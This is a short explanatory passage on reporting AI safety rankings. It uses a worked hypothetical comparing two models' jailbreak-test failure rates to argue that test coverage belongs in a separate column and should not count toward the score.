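Rankings need three pieces of information beside each score: how many tests it covers, how the model compares with others on the tests they share, and how bad the missing results would have to be to change the order. Suppose Heron 3 fails 10% of prompts on average across six of ten jailbreak tests, and a competitor, Teal 2, fails 14% across all ten. A ranking could print this:

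| | Heron 3 | Teal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 10% | 14% |
| Tests covered | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average on the six shared tests | 10% | 12% |
| Average on the other four tests | missing | 17% |

Heron 3 loses its lead if it fails more than 20% of prompts on average on the four missing tests. Teal 2 failed 17% on the same four, so the order would change if Heron 3 did just over three percentage points worse than Teal 2 on them. A reader who saw only the first row would think that Heron 3 was clearly safer.

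Readers may also mistake a complete record for evidence that a model is safe. If a ranking added points for coverage, a developer with ten terrible results could overtake one with eight good ones. Ulurmak and Kurban's advice to report disclosure separately from a model's behaviour applies here too, so the ranking should show coverage in its own column and leave it out of the score.
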